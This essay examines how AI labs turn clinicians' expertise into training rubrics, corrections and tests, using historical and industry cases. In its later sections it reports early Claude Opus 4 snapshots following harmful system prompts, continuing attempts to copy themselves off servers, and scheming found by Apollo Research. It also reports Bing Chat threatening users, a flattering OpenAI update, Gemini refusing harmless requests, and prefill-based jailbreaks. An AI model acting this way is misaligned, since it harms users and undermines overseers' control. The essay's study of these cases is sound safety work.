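A lab also cannot give every department a veto, meaning a criterion that sets an answer's score to zero if the answer fails it. With ten such criteria, if the grader wrongly failed good answers on each one 3 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, about 26 per cent of good answers would score zero (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Vetoes probably suit only the few criteria on which experts agree and graders rarely make mistakes.

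A lab should measure those errors directly, because overall agreement can conceal them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of two judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 out of 100 notes. If five of the notes were unsafe, one judge could have missed all five, which would make its veto useless. The other could have caught all five but wrongly failed five good notes, so its veto would block those as well.

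#### Changing a criterion instead

The clinician might notice that the problem is in the second row of the table. A trainer takes answering the question to mean supplying the number, but she thought the question was partly about whether dinner had been too much, and her reply addressed that. If they changed the criterion to "responds to what the user seems to need", her reply would gain 5 points and the calorie figure would lose 5. The scores would then be 17 for her reply, 11 for the refusal and 10 for the figure, so her reply would come first without a veto. If the lab still added one, the grader could wrongly veto her reply up to 35 per cent of the time before its average score fell below the refusal's.

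The new wording is harder to grade, though. "What the user seems to need" is the kind of broad principle that *RubricsTree* replaced with small yes-or-no questions. They could write some for this conversation, such as "Does the answer mention the sore throat?" and "Does it ask about dinner?" But a model could learn to mention every sore throat, and writing questions for each conversation takes the kind of time Shah and colleagues recorded.

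The trainer may also object for good reasons. In most conversations about pasta, someone who asks for a number needs one, and a vaguer criterion could let the model avoid answering plain questions everywhere. The expert and the trainer then disagree about how much directness to give up for a small group of users, which better wording can't resolve. Someone with authority over both goals has to decide.

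### Shared words that hide a disagreement

The clinician and the trainer could easily have approved the original rubric without noticing any of this. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, call the general danger a "counterfeit boundary object", which each side wrongly believes the other reads the same way. People who share a genuine boundary object know that they read it differently.

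Lasser-Chere and colleagues are mainly concerned with psychological words in AI governance, such as "learning", "values" and "trust". In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", limited their length and had the system disconnect when users mentioned feelings. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that describing the fault as a drift in the system's outputs would have made other remedies easier to see, such as a separate filter on those outputs. They concede that they can't show different vocabulary would have changed the engineering, and that limiting conversation length was defensible anyway. Their argument is conceptual, so it supports the possibility of such failures but doesn't indicate how common they are.

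This is a fair objection to relying on documents alone, because a signed-off rubric shows only that two people accepted the same wording. Labs can partly answer it by having people apply the document before they discuss it. If the clinician and the trainer separately scored the same ten answers, they would soon find that they differed by 5 points on the second criterion, and could discuss why. Zhang and colleagues did much the same with judge models, and used the disagreements to identify where the specification needed clearer definitions or more examples. The exercise will miss any difference that none of the ten answers brings out. Two people can also give the same score for incompatible reasons, which someone who understands both fields is more likely to notice.

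Some evidence suggests that a well-designed shared document helps people find problems. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which developers lay out a plan for an AI system as a series of blocks, and designers and product managers then examine each block with a checklist and simulated users. Eighteen practitioners in six teams identified 195 per cent more potentially harmful design choices with the tool than with a shared document and a standard worksheet, and rated the harms as more likely to occur. The study counted problems spotted in plans and didn't follow any of them into a finished system, so it doesn't show whether the developers understood the problems in the same way or acted on them.

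Some ambiguity may be worth keeping. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that uncertainty in the European Union's AI Act, within reasonable limits, gives regulators and developers room to work out what its abstract requirements mean in practice, and that settling the meaning too early would stop them learning. This argument applies fairly well to a behaviour specification, which a lab can revise as cases come in, but badly to a reward signal, because the training run needs a number for every answer. If the clinician and the trainer haven't decided before the run what counts as answering the question, the lab will train on whatever interpretation the grading model applies.

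## People who understand both the field and the training

Suppose the clinician and the trainer agree on what counts as answering the pasta question. A week later, the trainer finds a conversation in which a user mentions wearing two jumpers indoors and then asks for a half-marathon training plan. The rubric doesn't cover this case. The clinician would probably wonder about anorexia, because people who eat too little often feel cold and some exercise compulsively, but she is back at her clinic. Someone at the lab has to notice these signs themselves, or at least know when to ring her.

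### Physicists and engineers at the radar laboratory

The historian Peter Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting in which groups with different concepts work together through a limited shared language. He set out the idea at length in his 1997 book *Image and Logic*. His shorter essay *Trading Zone* starts from the puzzle of how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics manage to use one another's work even though they have their own journals and conferences, demand different kinds of proof, and sometimes disagree about what exists.

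Early in the twentieth century, for example, Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein did not all mean the same thing by the mass of an electron. Abraham and Lorentz thought it came entirely from the electron's electromagnetic field, and Einstein built his theory without that assumption. Yet all four accepted that an experimenter's measurements of fast electrons were relevant to their theories. Lorentz thought the results refuted his theory, while Einstein questioned how well the experimenter had done the work.

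Galison's later essay *Trading with the Enemy* compares such exchanges with barter. Two people who swap a salt shaker for a statuette have to agree on the swap, but one may see a religious object where the other sees an ornament. The electron physicists traded by post, so people don't always have to be in the same room. But their trade was unusually well defined, because they exchanged a predicted number for a measured one.

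Building radar needed closer contact between specialists. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in late 1940 in a single room, with an area for each of the five electronic parts of a radar set. Physicists and electrical engineers sat at neighbouring desks. An experimental physicist complained that seminars seldom went into enough detail and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". He wanted people from different specialties in the same working group.

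The theorist Julian Schwinger had to give engineers a way to calculate what microwaves would do in metal pipes and cavities. Ordinary circuit theory failed because microwaves are about as long as the usual components, so the components radiate the energy away. Schwinger's group derived practical rules from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. He then borrowed the "equivalent circuit" from engineering. To include a loudspeaker in a calculation, engineers replaced it on paper with a few imaginary electrical components that had the same effect on the rest of the circuit. Schwinger did the same for microwave cavities, so engineers could use algebra instead of solving Maxwell's equations each time.

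Galison insists this was not translation, because neither group had used the new circuit elements before. The physicists and engineers had made up a small third language. He compares it to a pidgin, a simplified language people invent to trade, which can grow into a creole that children learn as their first language.

A clinician and a trainer could do something similar. The trainer needs to know which earlier remarks should change which later answers, and how, but he doesn't need a theory of why people purge. They might call such a remark a "carry" and label the carries in conversations, although neither eating disorder clinics nor AI labs use the word that way. Like an equivalent circuit, the scheme would work only under the conditions its makers had in mind, so a list of carries for purging would miss people at risk of suicide by jumping.

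The radar laboratory had advantages that an AI lab may lack. It was part of a wartime effort that spent almost $3 billion on radar, and everyone in it wanted the same device. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* also draws on the laboratory, and the word "temporary" in its title suggests a risk for AI labs. If a lab assembles experts for only one launch, nobody there may remember a year later what terms such as "carry" meant.

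The planners of Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, had a less demanding arrangement. Theorists and experimenters kept their separate work, and nobody tried to turn one group into the other. The two groups met at a joint seminar every Friday and talked informally in offices, the cafeteria and airports.

### Cooperation by consent and by coercion

Most of Galison's examples involve people who wanted to cooperate. In 2007, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with Michael Gorman, classified trading zones by whether the groups cooperate willingly and whether they stay distinct.

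| | The groups stay distinct | The groups come to share one culture |
|---|---|---|
| By consent | Fractionated: they share an object, or some people learn the other group's language | Interlanguage: a new field develops with its own language, as biochemistry did |
| By coercion | Enforced: one group does what the other demands without needing to understand it | Subversive: one group's language and methods displace the other's |

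A lab that pays clinicians by the label, never explains what the labels are for and ignores their objections is close to an enforced zone, although the clinicians can leave. The lab will get its labels, but the clinicians probably won't tell it if the labelling scheme is wrong. A subversive zone is harder to notice. Clinicians who work at a lab for a long time may start to describe their worries only as refusal rates and failed test cases, and everyone may take this for good communication.

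Most labs probably want a fractionated trading zone, in which groups cooperate but stay separate, because clinicians and trainers have no reason to merge into one profession. Collins, Evans and Gorman described two ways to connect such groups, through a boundary object, such as a rubric, or through a person who has learned the other group's language.

### Interactional expertise

Plaisance and Kennedy define interactional expertise as the ability to speak the language of a discipline. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish it from contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work. A hospital manager who can argue sensibly with surgeons about an operation, but could not perform it, has interactional but not contributory expertise. *Interactional Expertise*, a page by the University of Waterloo's CoLab, suggests that the concept can also give standing to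 people others would not see as experts. In eating disorders, that might include a parent who has spent ten years in waiting rooms and support groups.

The test for interactional expertise is an imitation game, named after the parlour game that Alan Turing adapted for machines. *Interactional expertise and the imitation game* (Evans and Collins, 2010) describes it. A judge who practises the field writes questions. A practitioner and someone who knows only the field's language answer in writing, each trying to pass as a practitioner. If the judge can't tell them apart better than by guessing, the person who knows only the language has interactional expertise.

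Collins and colleagues tried this with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. Judges with normal colour vision could not reliably identify them. People without perfect pitch were much easier to catch when they pretended to have it, presumably because they had not grown up hearing people talk about it. Collins also took the test himself, after decades of studying gravitational-wave physicists. He and a physicist answered seven questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven were unsure, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

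The test is small, with seven questions and nine judges. It also measures how well someone answers questions, but the clinician's most useful skill is noticing the tap when nobody has asked about it. A language model can discuss the signs of purging fluently and still give the calorie figure. A lab could adapt the game by giving a trainer and a clinician the same ordinary transcripts and asking each to write down anything that worries them. A second clinician would then guess who wrote which notes. A judge guessing at random on ten pairs of notes would get eight or more right about one time in 18. A score that high would therefore suggest the trainer still misses things or describes them differently.

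A reviewer in American Scientist also objected that the idea of expertise in Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant, but fits less well when several compete. Therapists, dietitians and emergency doctors might all claim expertise on the calorie question. A trainer who had learned to talk like a therapist could pass the imitation game and still not know what a dietitian would object to.

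### Brokers at the Dutch police

A broker carries knowledge between two groups, and the Dutch police gave this job to staff who had mastered neither group's work. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the result. One of the researchers spent 565 hours observing intelligence officers at a city police station, helped with their work, and interviewed 33 people, including data scientists and police managers.

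Police data scientists had built a system that predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. It used 47 variables, including average house prices and the time since the last burglary, and it coloured squares on a map without showing why. The intelligence officers had to make these maps useful to police managers. The data scientists worked in another building, met the officers about twice a year, and assumed that the officers didn't need to know how the system worked.

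At first, the officers just copied out the predictions. Making a weekly list took 168 selections from a drop-down menu, and managers found the list too long and vague to use. The officers then asked police staff what would help. They cut the list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two, deleted predictions that made no sense to them, and added details such as old locks or likely suspects. Managers were pleased and invited them to regular meetings.

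The officers also tried to pass knowledge back to the developers. Victims who had been out all day often reported a burglary as happening between, say, 8:00 and 18:00. The officers worked out that the system used the start of that period, which made burglaries seem to happen in the morning. When they suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. An officer also reported that the system was predicting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed, and the lead data scientist answered that "it really was a parking area".

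Eventually the officers gave up on the system. They had someone build a spreadsheet tool that summarised past crimes, based their advice on that summary and their own judgement, and presented the advice on a single slide. Managers usually followed it without knowing that it was largely no longer based on the system's predictions.

The officers' advice may have been better than the algorithm's predictions, but nobody seems to have compared them. Burglaries at the station fell by 47 per cent in a year, before the officers had fully replaced the system. Managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, but Waardenburg and colleagues point out that criminals may have been moving to cybercrime. The clearer harm was that managers were wrong about where the advice came from, and the data scientists could no longer learn from how the police used their predictions.

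The opacity of machine learning seems to explain only part of the replacement, although Waardenburg and colleagues treat it as the main cause. The system used logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each variable. One officer said that even the top three reasons for each prediction would help, and the data scientists could probably have produced a rough version. Correlated variables would have made the reasons imperfect, but the officers could have checked them against their own knowledge. Large language models are far more opaque, so a broker at an AI lab may be tempted to make the same kind of replacement, and with better reason. After a year of watching trainers ignore long explanations, such a broker might reduce everything clinicians say to "be gentle about food", and the trainers might welcome the brevity.

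### Finding the right expert to ask

Developers can also go to the experts themselves. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran's *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* studies developers who did this at a large fashion company between 2019 and 2023. The same developers worked on two AI tools, one for distributing stock to shops and one for scheduling shop staff. In both projects, they had no authority over the experts and used much the same interviews and observation.

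| | Distributing stock | Scheduling staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 10 allocators, without needing anyone's approval | About 180 store managers, with finance and district managers also claiming a say |
| How developers reached them | The allocators' supervisor emailed them all | Through regional and then district managers, store by store |
| Place in the experts' job | The core of it | One duty among many |
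| Variation between experts | Small | Large, depending on the shop and the manager's experience |
| Result | A sales forecasting tool that allocators quickly adopted | A tool with no discernible effect, which executives dropped |

The allocators said they often overrode the existing sales forecasts. They agreed about why, though even they found some of their reasons hard to put into words, and one described "a feeling you get after doing this for a while". The developers could see that better forecasts would help, and they knew how to forecast, so they didn't need to reproduce that feeling.

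For scheduling, the developers started with the finance managers, who worked in the same office and suspected that some store managers lacked the skill to schedule efficiently. The developers sorted the stores into nine groups and picked a manager from each, but after much effort they reached only five. On one store visit, they waited nearly half an hour and then met only the assistant manager.

The store managers had reasons for what finance saw as waste. One had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the company's spreadsheet allowed 1,814. Another admitted adjusting the spreadsheet's inputs until it gave the required answer. Store managers gave their most senior sales staff a full 40 hours because cutting them would cause resentment. District managers wanted schedules to follow the number of customers. Under pressure to finish, the developers chose finance's goal, mainly because finance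 had been the most involved.

The same developers worked on both projects, so individual skill is unlikely to explain the difference. But these are two projects at one company, and they differed in several ways, so the study can't show which of these mattered most. Scheduling was also partly a conflict of interests, which more interviews would not have settled.

An AI lab could easily make the mistake of consulting whichever expert is nearby. If it employs one doctor, trainers will probably ask that doctor about eating disorders, medication and grief. Improving someone else's chatbot is a minor part of an outside clinician's week, but the lab can pay for her time. Before asking for an answer, it can also ask several kinds of specialist who they think should decide the question.

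### Working on the same unfinished material

People from different fields seem to understand each other better with something concrete in front of them. *Bridging Knowledge Gaps in Clinical AI* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with six clinical and seven technical experts from two projects on AI for remote speech therapy. It uses activity theory, which describes work by who does it, what they are working on, their tools and rules, their community and how they divide the labour. Comparing the two groups' descriptions can show where their work conflicts.

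Clinicians and technical staff clashed over how to categorize the data, because the clinicians wanted useful patient records and the technical staff wanted a model they could deploy. Even the word "model" could mean different things to them. In their Zoom meetings, real clinical data gave them something to discuss, and people who knew both fields translated at critical points. But all 13 people were academic researchers, so they may have had more patience for such discussions than a trainer with a launch date.

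*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) found something similar in industry, based on interviews with 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. In ordinary software development, designers specify what users need and engineers build it, and neither has to see the details of the other's work. AI makes this separation hard to keep. For example, in an app that turns emails into to-do items, designers have to help decide which emails are representative, what counts as a task, and what should happen when the model is unsure.

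Successful teams worked around the separation with "leaky abstractions", rough, improvised representations that expose details the other side would not normally see. They also waited to commit to a solution. These are people's own accounts of what worked, but the advice takes little effort to try. A trainer could show the clinician 20 raw answers from a half-finished model while it is still easy to change course. She might notice within minutes that the model has learned to mention sore throats to everyone.

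Closer collaboration can also create new divisions. *Co-creation with machine learning* (van Krimpen and van der Voort, 2025) reports a year-long study of a Dutch inspectorate where a team of six from different departments built a tool to detect illegal sales of greenhouse gases. End users, mainly inspectors, labelled online advertisements, and the tool learned to score new ones for risk. Some boundaries between developers and users blurred, others persisted and new ones appeared. Van Krimpen and van der Voort call this a waterbed effect, because pressing down in one place raises the surface elsewhere. In an AI lab, a clinician who joins the trainers' meetings may understand the trainers well after six months but find that her colleagues at the clinic no longer understand her.

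### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Most of these studies are about people who pass on facts or judgements, but Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had to help product staff apply principles to their designs. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote company-wide rules. According to the newsletter *Platformer*, a former member of Ethics and Society said that product staff would read the principles and not know how they applied, so the team's job was to show them how, and to create rules where none existed.

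One of its methods was a card game called Judgment Call. Players drew a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a star rating, then wrote an imaginary product review from that person's point of view. To write a one-star review as a worried parent, a designer had to turn "fairness" or "privacy" into a specific complaint about a feature.

Before Microsoft released its Bing image generator, team members also warned that it could take work from artists and suggested blocking living artists' names from prompts. Former members told *Platformer* that the company tested the product without adopting the suggestion. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

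Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023. Former members said this left nobody to look at the design of AI products as a whole and exposed users and the company to risk. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it was increasing its overall investment in responsible AI work. Still, to replace the team, the office would have had to take on a different kind of work, because working out which prompts to block takes more knowledge of a product than writing a rule that it should respect artists.

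### Choosing who carries the knowledge

A lab can hire a broker, have a trainer learn the field, or teach an expert enough about training to work with trainers directly. The entries below are judgements based partly on the cases above. None of those cases comes from the training of a leading chat model, so a lab should check the entries against its own experience.

| | Broker | Trainer who learns the field | Expert who learns about training |
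|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A salary, plus regular time from both groups | Months of a trainer's time and many hours of experts' time | A salary, and less time for the expert's own practice |
| Speed | Can start within weeks and cover several fields | Slow at first, then quick, because nobody has to pass on a message | Quick to spot faults, slower to suggest changes that trainers can use |
| How it fails | The broker's views replace the expert's | The trainer learns to sound like an expert and stops asking | The expert loses touch with practice, or raises only what is easy to train |
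| Sign of failure | Nobody can trace a recommendation to a conversation and a named expert | Calls to experts stop, and the trainer's judgements on new cases drift from theirs | Practising colleagues disagree with her about new cases |

A broker adds a step where people can misunderstand each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broker agrees with the clinician on 90 per cent of yes-or-no judgements about whether a conversation is worrying, and the trainer agrees with the broker on 90 per cent. If their errors are independent, the trainer will agree with the clinician only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for cases where the two errors cancel out). A trainer who learned directly from the clinician and agreed with her 85 per cent of the time would do better, even though the broker was good at the job.

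But no trainer can learn psychiatry, contract law and child protection. A broker makes sense for fields that come up occasionally, provided the broker passes on the original conversation and the expert's own words along with any summary. The expert should also see what the trainers did with her advice. At the police station, this would have meant telling the data scientists that nobody was using their maps. Regular meetings between experts and trainers would help too, because brokers can't easily replace what people have heard for themselves.

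Having a trainer learn the field is worthwhile when the same kind of problem will recur for years, but the knowledge is lost if that person leaves. For eating disorders, it is probably better to teach the expert about training. She doesn't need to know how to run a training job, but she does need to know that a reward signal compares answers and that a rule written for one conversation may affect thousands of others. She might learn this in a few weeks of working beside a trainer, who would need longer to learn to recognise an eating disorder.

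The lab might employ her for one day a week, so that she keeps seeing patients and hearing about new tricks and slang. She could spend part of that day reading ordinary transcripts with the trainers, as well as flagged ones. The arrangement is probably working if a trainer later rings her about a conversation that the rubric would have passed, because it mentions two jumpers and a half-marathon.

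## Putting the correction into training and checking the result

A trainer who calls the clinician about the two jumpers may agree on a correction with her within the hour. But the correction can be lost over the following weeks, as many people assemble datasets, adjust reward signals and train successive versions of the model. In 2025, Anthropic's staff accidentally left a correction out of a new model, although they already had the training data for it.

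### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), its report on testing the model, covers several early snapshots, which are copies saved partway through training. The most worrying fault was that the snapshots readily followed harmful instructions in the system prompt. Operators, the developers who build products on Claude, can write their own system prompts. In one test, the system prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and it placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities. Early snapshots also complied almost every time when the system prompt told them to help a medical advice app sell sham products.

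While investigating, Anthropic's staff discovered that they had omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Somebody had presumably foreseen the danger and prepared training data to address it. More reports from testers or better rubrics would not have prevented the omission, because it happened when the training data was being assembled.

Restoring the dataset was not enough, and staff had to change the fine-tuning in several ways. Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the sole cause. In the test with the sham products, the final model again complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. It still took harmful actions very occasionally, generally when a tester combined a harmful system prompt with a long "prefill", which is text the user writes as if the model had already said it. Because staff made several changes, it is hard to tell how much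 the missing data mattered.

Someone could have caught the omission early by comparing the list of datasets with the previous model's list and asking for a reason for every difference. The other causes would not have shown up in a list. To catch those, a lab has to run the same behavioural test on each snapshot.

A correction can also come too late to have much effect. Once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun a viable attempt to copy itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Ordinary training had not substantially penalised this, and Anthropic added targeted training against it only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. Anthropic was not immediately concerned, because the model rarely started such attempts and Anthropic considered its security good enough to stop them.

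### Where a lab can change the behaviour

A lab can change what users see through the training data, the reward signal, the system prompt or an output filter (a separate program that checks answers and can block them). The speeds below are rough judgements and exclude testing time.

| Place | Speed | Reach | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Days or weeks for fine-tuning, months for pretraining | Every product that uses the new version of the model | The model learns only the examples' wording, or applies the lesson too widely |
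| Reward signal | Days or weeks, because the model needs more reinforcement learning | Every product that uses the new version | Other qualities get worse, or the model finds a cheap way to score well |
| System prompt | Minutes or hours | Only products whose system prompt the lab writes | The instruction applies to every conversation there, including those that don't need it |
| Output filter | Days or weeks to build, less to adjust | Only products on which the lab runs it | It blocks good answers, and the model keeps its tendency |

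When people can demonstrate the correct behaviour, training data is the natural place for a correction, but it may not remove the fault completely. Claude Opus 4 had a second fault, in which an early snapshot sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company, as if it had really been involved in the model's training. The company came from an Anthropic experiment on deception. The pretraining data included about 150,000 public transcripts from that experiment, without the system prompts that explained its fictional setting. Anthropic wrote a fine-tuning dataset that paired the experiment's prompts with answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that the transcripts had not influenced. This largely removed the fault, but not completely. For future models, Anthropic is adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can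 keep them out of pretraining.

A reward signal suits corrections that an expert can recognise more easily than write out. It also affects far more than the case that prompted it, because it scores every kind of answer the model tries in training, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users. Even when a safety criterion is correct, the points for everything else can outweigh it, as the rubric for the pasta question showed.

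The quickest way to respond to a fault is to change the system prompt. Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat models. Simon Willison, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), compares them to warning signs, which usually hint at a past mistake. A line in a prompt may be the clearest trace of an old fault, but developers who write their own system prompts don't get the line, so their users still encounter the fault. The line can also hide the fault from the lab's own trainers if they test only the finished chat product. The trainers should therefore test the next model with and without the line, and delete it once the model no longer needs it.

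Output filters work best against severe content that can be recognised from the answer alone. Anthropic's core safety commitments for Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on layers of protection outside the model. However, a filter that checks only the answer has no basis for blocking a correct calorie figure. Rare faults are also difficult for filters. In an invented example, a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the bad answers but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the good ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would stop 95 bad answers and 999 good ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes. That may be acceptable for blocking instructions on making a weapon, but it would be hard to defend for everyday questions about food.

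A lab can add a line to the system prompt on the day it confirms a fault, then put the lasting correction into the next round of training. But if the line stops the complaints, the lab may never make the training change.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when asked for football players or someone walking a dog, because its users come from all over the world. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a white veterinarian or a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests altogether.

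The correction was reasonable for the requests Google had in mind. If its staff had tested only football players and dog walkers, the correction would have looked like a complete success. To find the fault, they needed to test similar requests that it should have left alone. Raghavan's short post gives no figures, and it doesn't show how common the errors were, what tests Google had run, or whether the tuning consisted of training or added instructions.

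Every correction needs two sets of test cases, one in which the answer should change and one in which it should stay the same. The cases in the second set should resemble those in the first as closely as possible. Experts can help choose these cases because they know which ordinary cases resemble the dangerous ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a thorough review goes out of date when the design changes. During the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, some of the officials assessing it never heard that Boeing had made one piece of the plane's software much more powerful.

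The software, MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), pushed the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Originally it could act only at high speed, in conditions that airliners don't normally encounter, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, roughly four times the original.

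The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) traced who knew about this inside the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

| FAA office | Its job | What it knew of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training requirements | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing certification work that the FAA had delegated to Boeing | Nothing until after the first crash |
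| Aircraft Certification Office | Test flights | Its staff knew, because the redesign affected their tests, but they didn't tell the other offices |

Boeing's managers approved the redesign at a meeting on the morning of 30 March 2016. A little over three hours after the meeting began, the company's chief technical pilot asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The official who agreed was still thinking of the old version of MCAS, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the new one. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. In both crashes, bad data from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

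The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's low-speed function. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. Information about hazards also reached the FAA too late to influence the design.

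Boeing replied that it had told the FAA and foreign regulators about the change many times, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded MCAS during test flights. This is compatible with the committee's account, because Boeing could have told some FAA staff repeatedly without reaching the people whose decisions depended on the old limit. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) acknowledges that the committee's majority staff wrote the report, which gives it a political side. But the international review, which had no part in writing it, reached the same conclusion about the documents.

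Better notice might not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS also depended on one sensor at a time and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Officials who knew about the 2.5 degrees might still have approved the system, but they would at least have been judging the plane that went into service.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers highlight any change in what a system does as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard rating. The last condition matters because the people making a change often think it is small. A lab could apply the same rule by giving each outside reviewer a list of later changes to the model, including those its engineers consider irrelevant to the review.

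Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4, although there the later changes were meant to make the model safer. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo found so much scheming that it advised against deploying that snapshot at all. Anthropic attributes most, but not all, of the scheming to the model's readiness to follow harmful system prompts, which Anthropic had not yet corrected. Anthropic did not have results from the same evaluations on the final model, and relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that it behaved roughly like other models in use. That conclusion may well be right, but rerunning Apollo's tests would have provided much stronger evidence.

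### What a clean test can show

If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that *n* independent, randomly chosen prompts all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, by the same calculation as for ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania.

| Test prompts | Chance of missing the fault entirely |
|---|---|
| 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 responses, a lab that runs 200 prompts will get a clean result about 82 per cent of the time even if it has fixed nothing. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, it needs about 3,000 prompts (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994). Dividing three by the fault rate gives approximately the same number.

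If a lab checks 3,000 answers after a correction and all are clean, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is now below one in 1,000. If the rate was one in 1,000 before the correction, this shows only that the correction has probably helped. To show with the same confidence that the rate has fallen below one in 10,000, the lab would need about 30,000 clean answers.

The lab needs far fewer tests if it uses only conversations that could trigger the failure. Suppose one conversation in 500 follows the pattern the clinician described and the model gets half of these wrong, which again makes one in 1,000 overall. If the lab tests only conversations of this kind, 59 clean answers in a row show with the same confidence that the failure rate among them is below 5 per cent (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The overall rate from this pattern would then be below one in 10,000. Showing this with random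 conversations would take nearly 30,000 of them, instead of 59 good examples from an expert.

The saving depends on how well those examples represent real conversations. Fifty-nine rewordings of one transcript mostly test the model on that transcript, and it may still fail on a hint that none of them contains. Random prompts are still needed to find faults that nobody has described.

If the model that grades the answers misses one fault in five, the lab needs about 3,750 prompts instead of 3,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers, a run of 3,000 will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real faults the lab would expect, and somebody has to read them all.

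Detecting side effects also takes large samples. If a correction doubles the rate of needless refusals from 1 to 2 per cent, the lab needs to run roughly 2,300 ordinary prompts on each version, old and new, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With smaller samples, the lab can easily miss the harm a correction does.

A test also loses its value once its prompts get into the training data. Because of the 150,000 transcripts, Anthropic could no longer rely on evaluations based on that experiment for Claude Opus 4. When an expert supplies examples, the lab should set some aside for testing before training on the rest.

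### How often red-team findings lead to a fix

No study cited here reports what share of red-team findings lead to a lasting correction. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It examined public accounts of six exercises on models including GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Claude. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers used or proposed various remedies, but for publicly available models they often gave no specifics. There was also no standard for reporting improvements, so it was often hard to tell whether anyone had dealt with the risks. The developers may have done much more than they published, and all the exercises took place before 2024.

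Interviews give a better idea of how findings get lost. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who carried out red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven said it started only after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release. By then, a fault in the basic design is expensive to fix. One team broke into the systems behind a weather prediction product and paused its sensors. Their furious leaders ordered them to stop the attacks, and the defending team had no way to fix the weakness.

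On the fifth day of an exercise, another tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble. A third person recalled a manager telling testers to think of new attacks, since engineers would already have fixed any attacks documented online. A quick retest would have shown whether those fixes had been made. Ren and colleagues' sample is small, and more than half of the red-teamers had under a year's experience, so the interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often.

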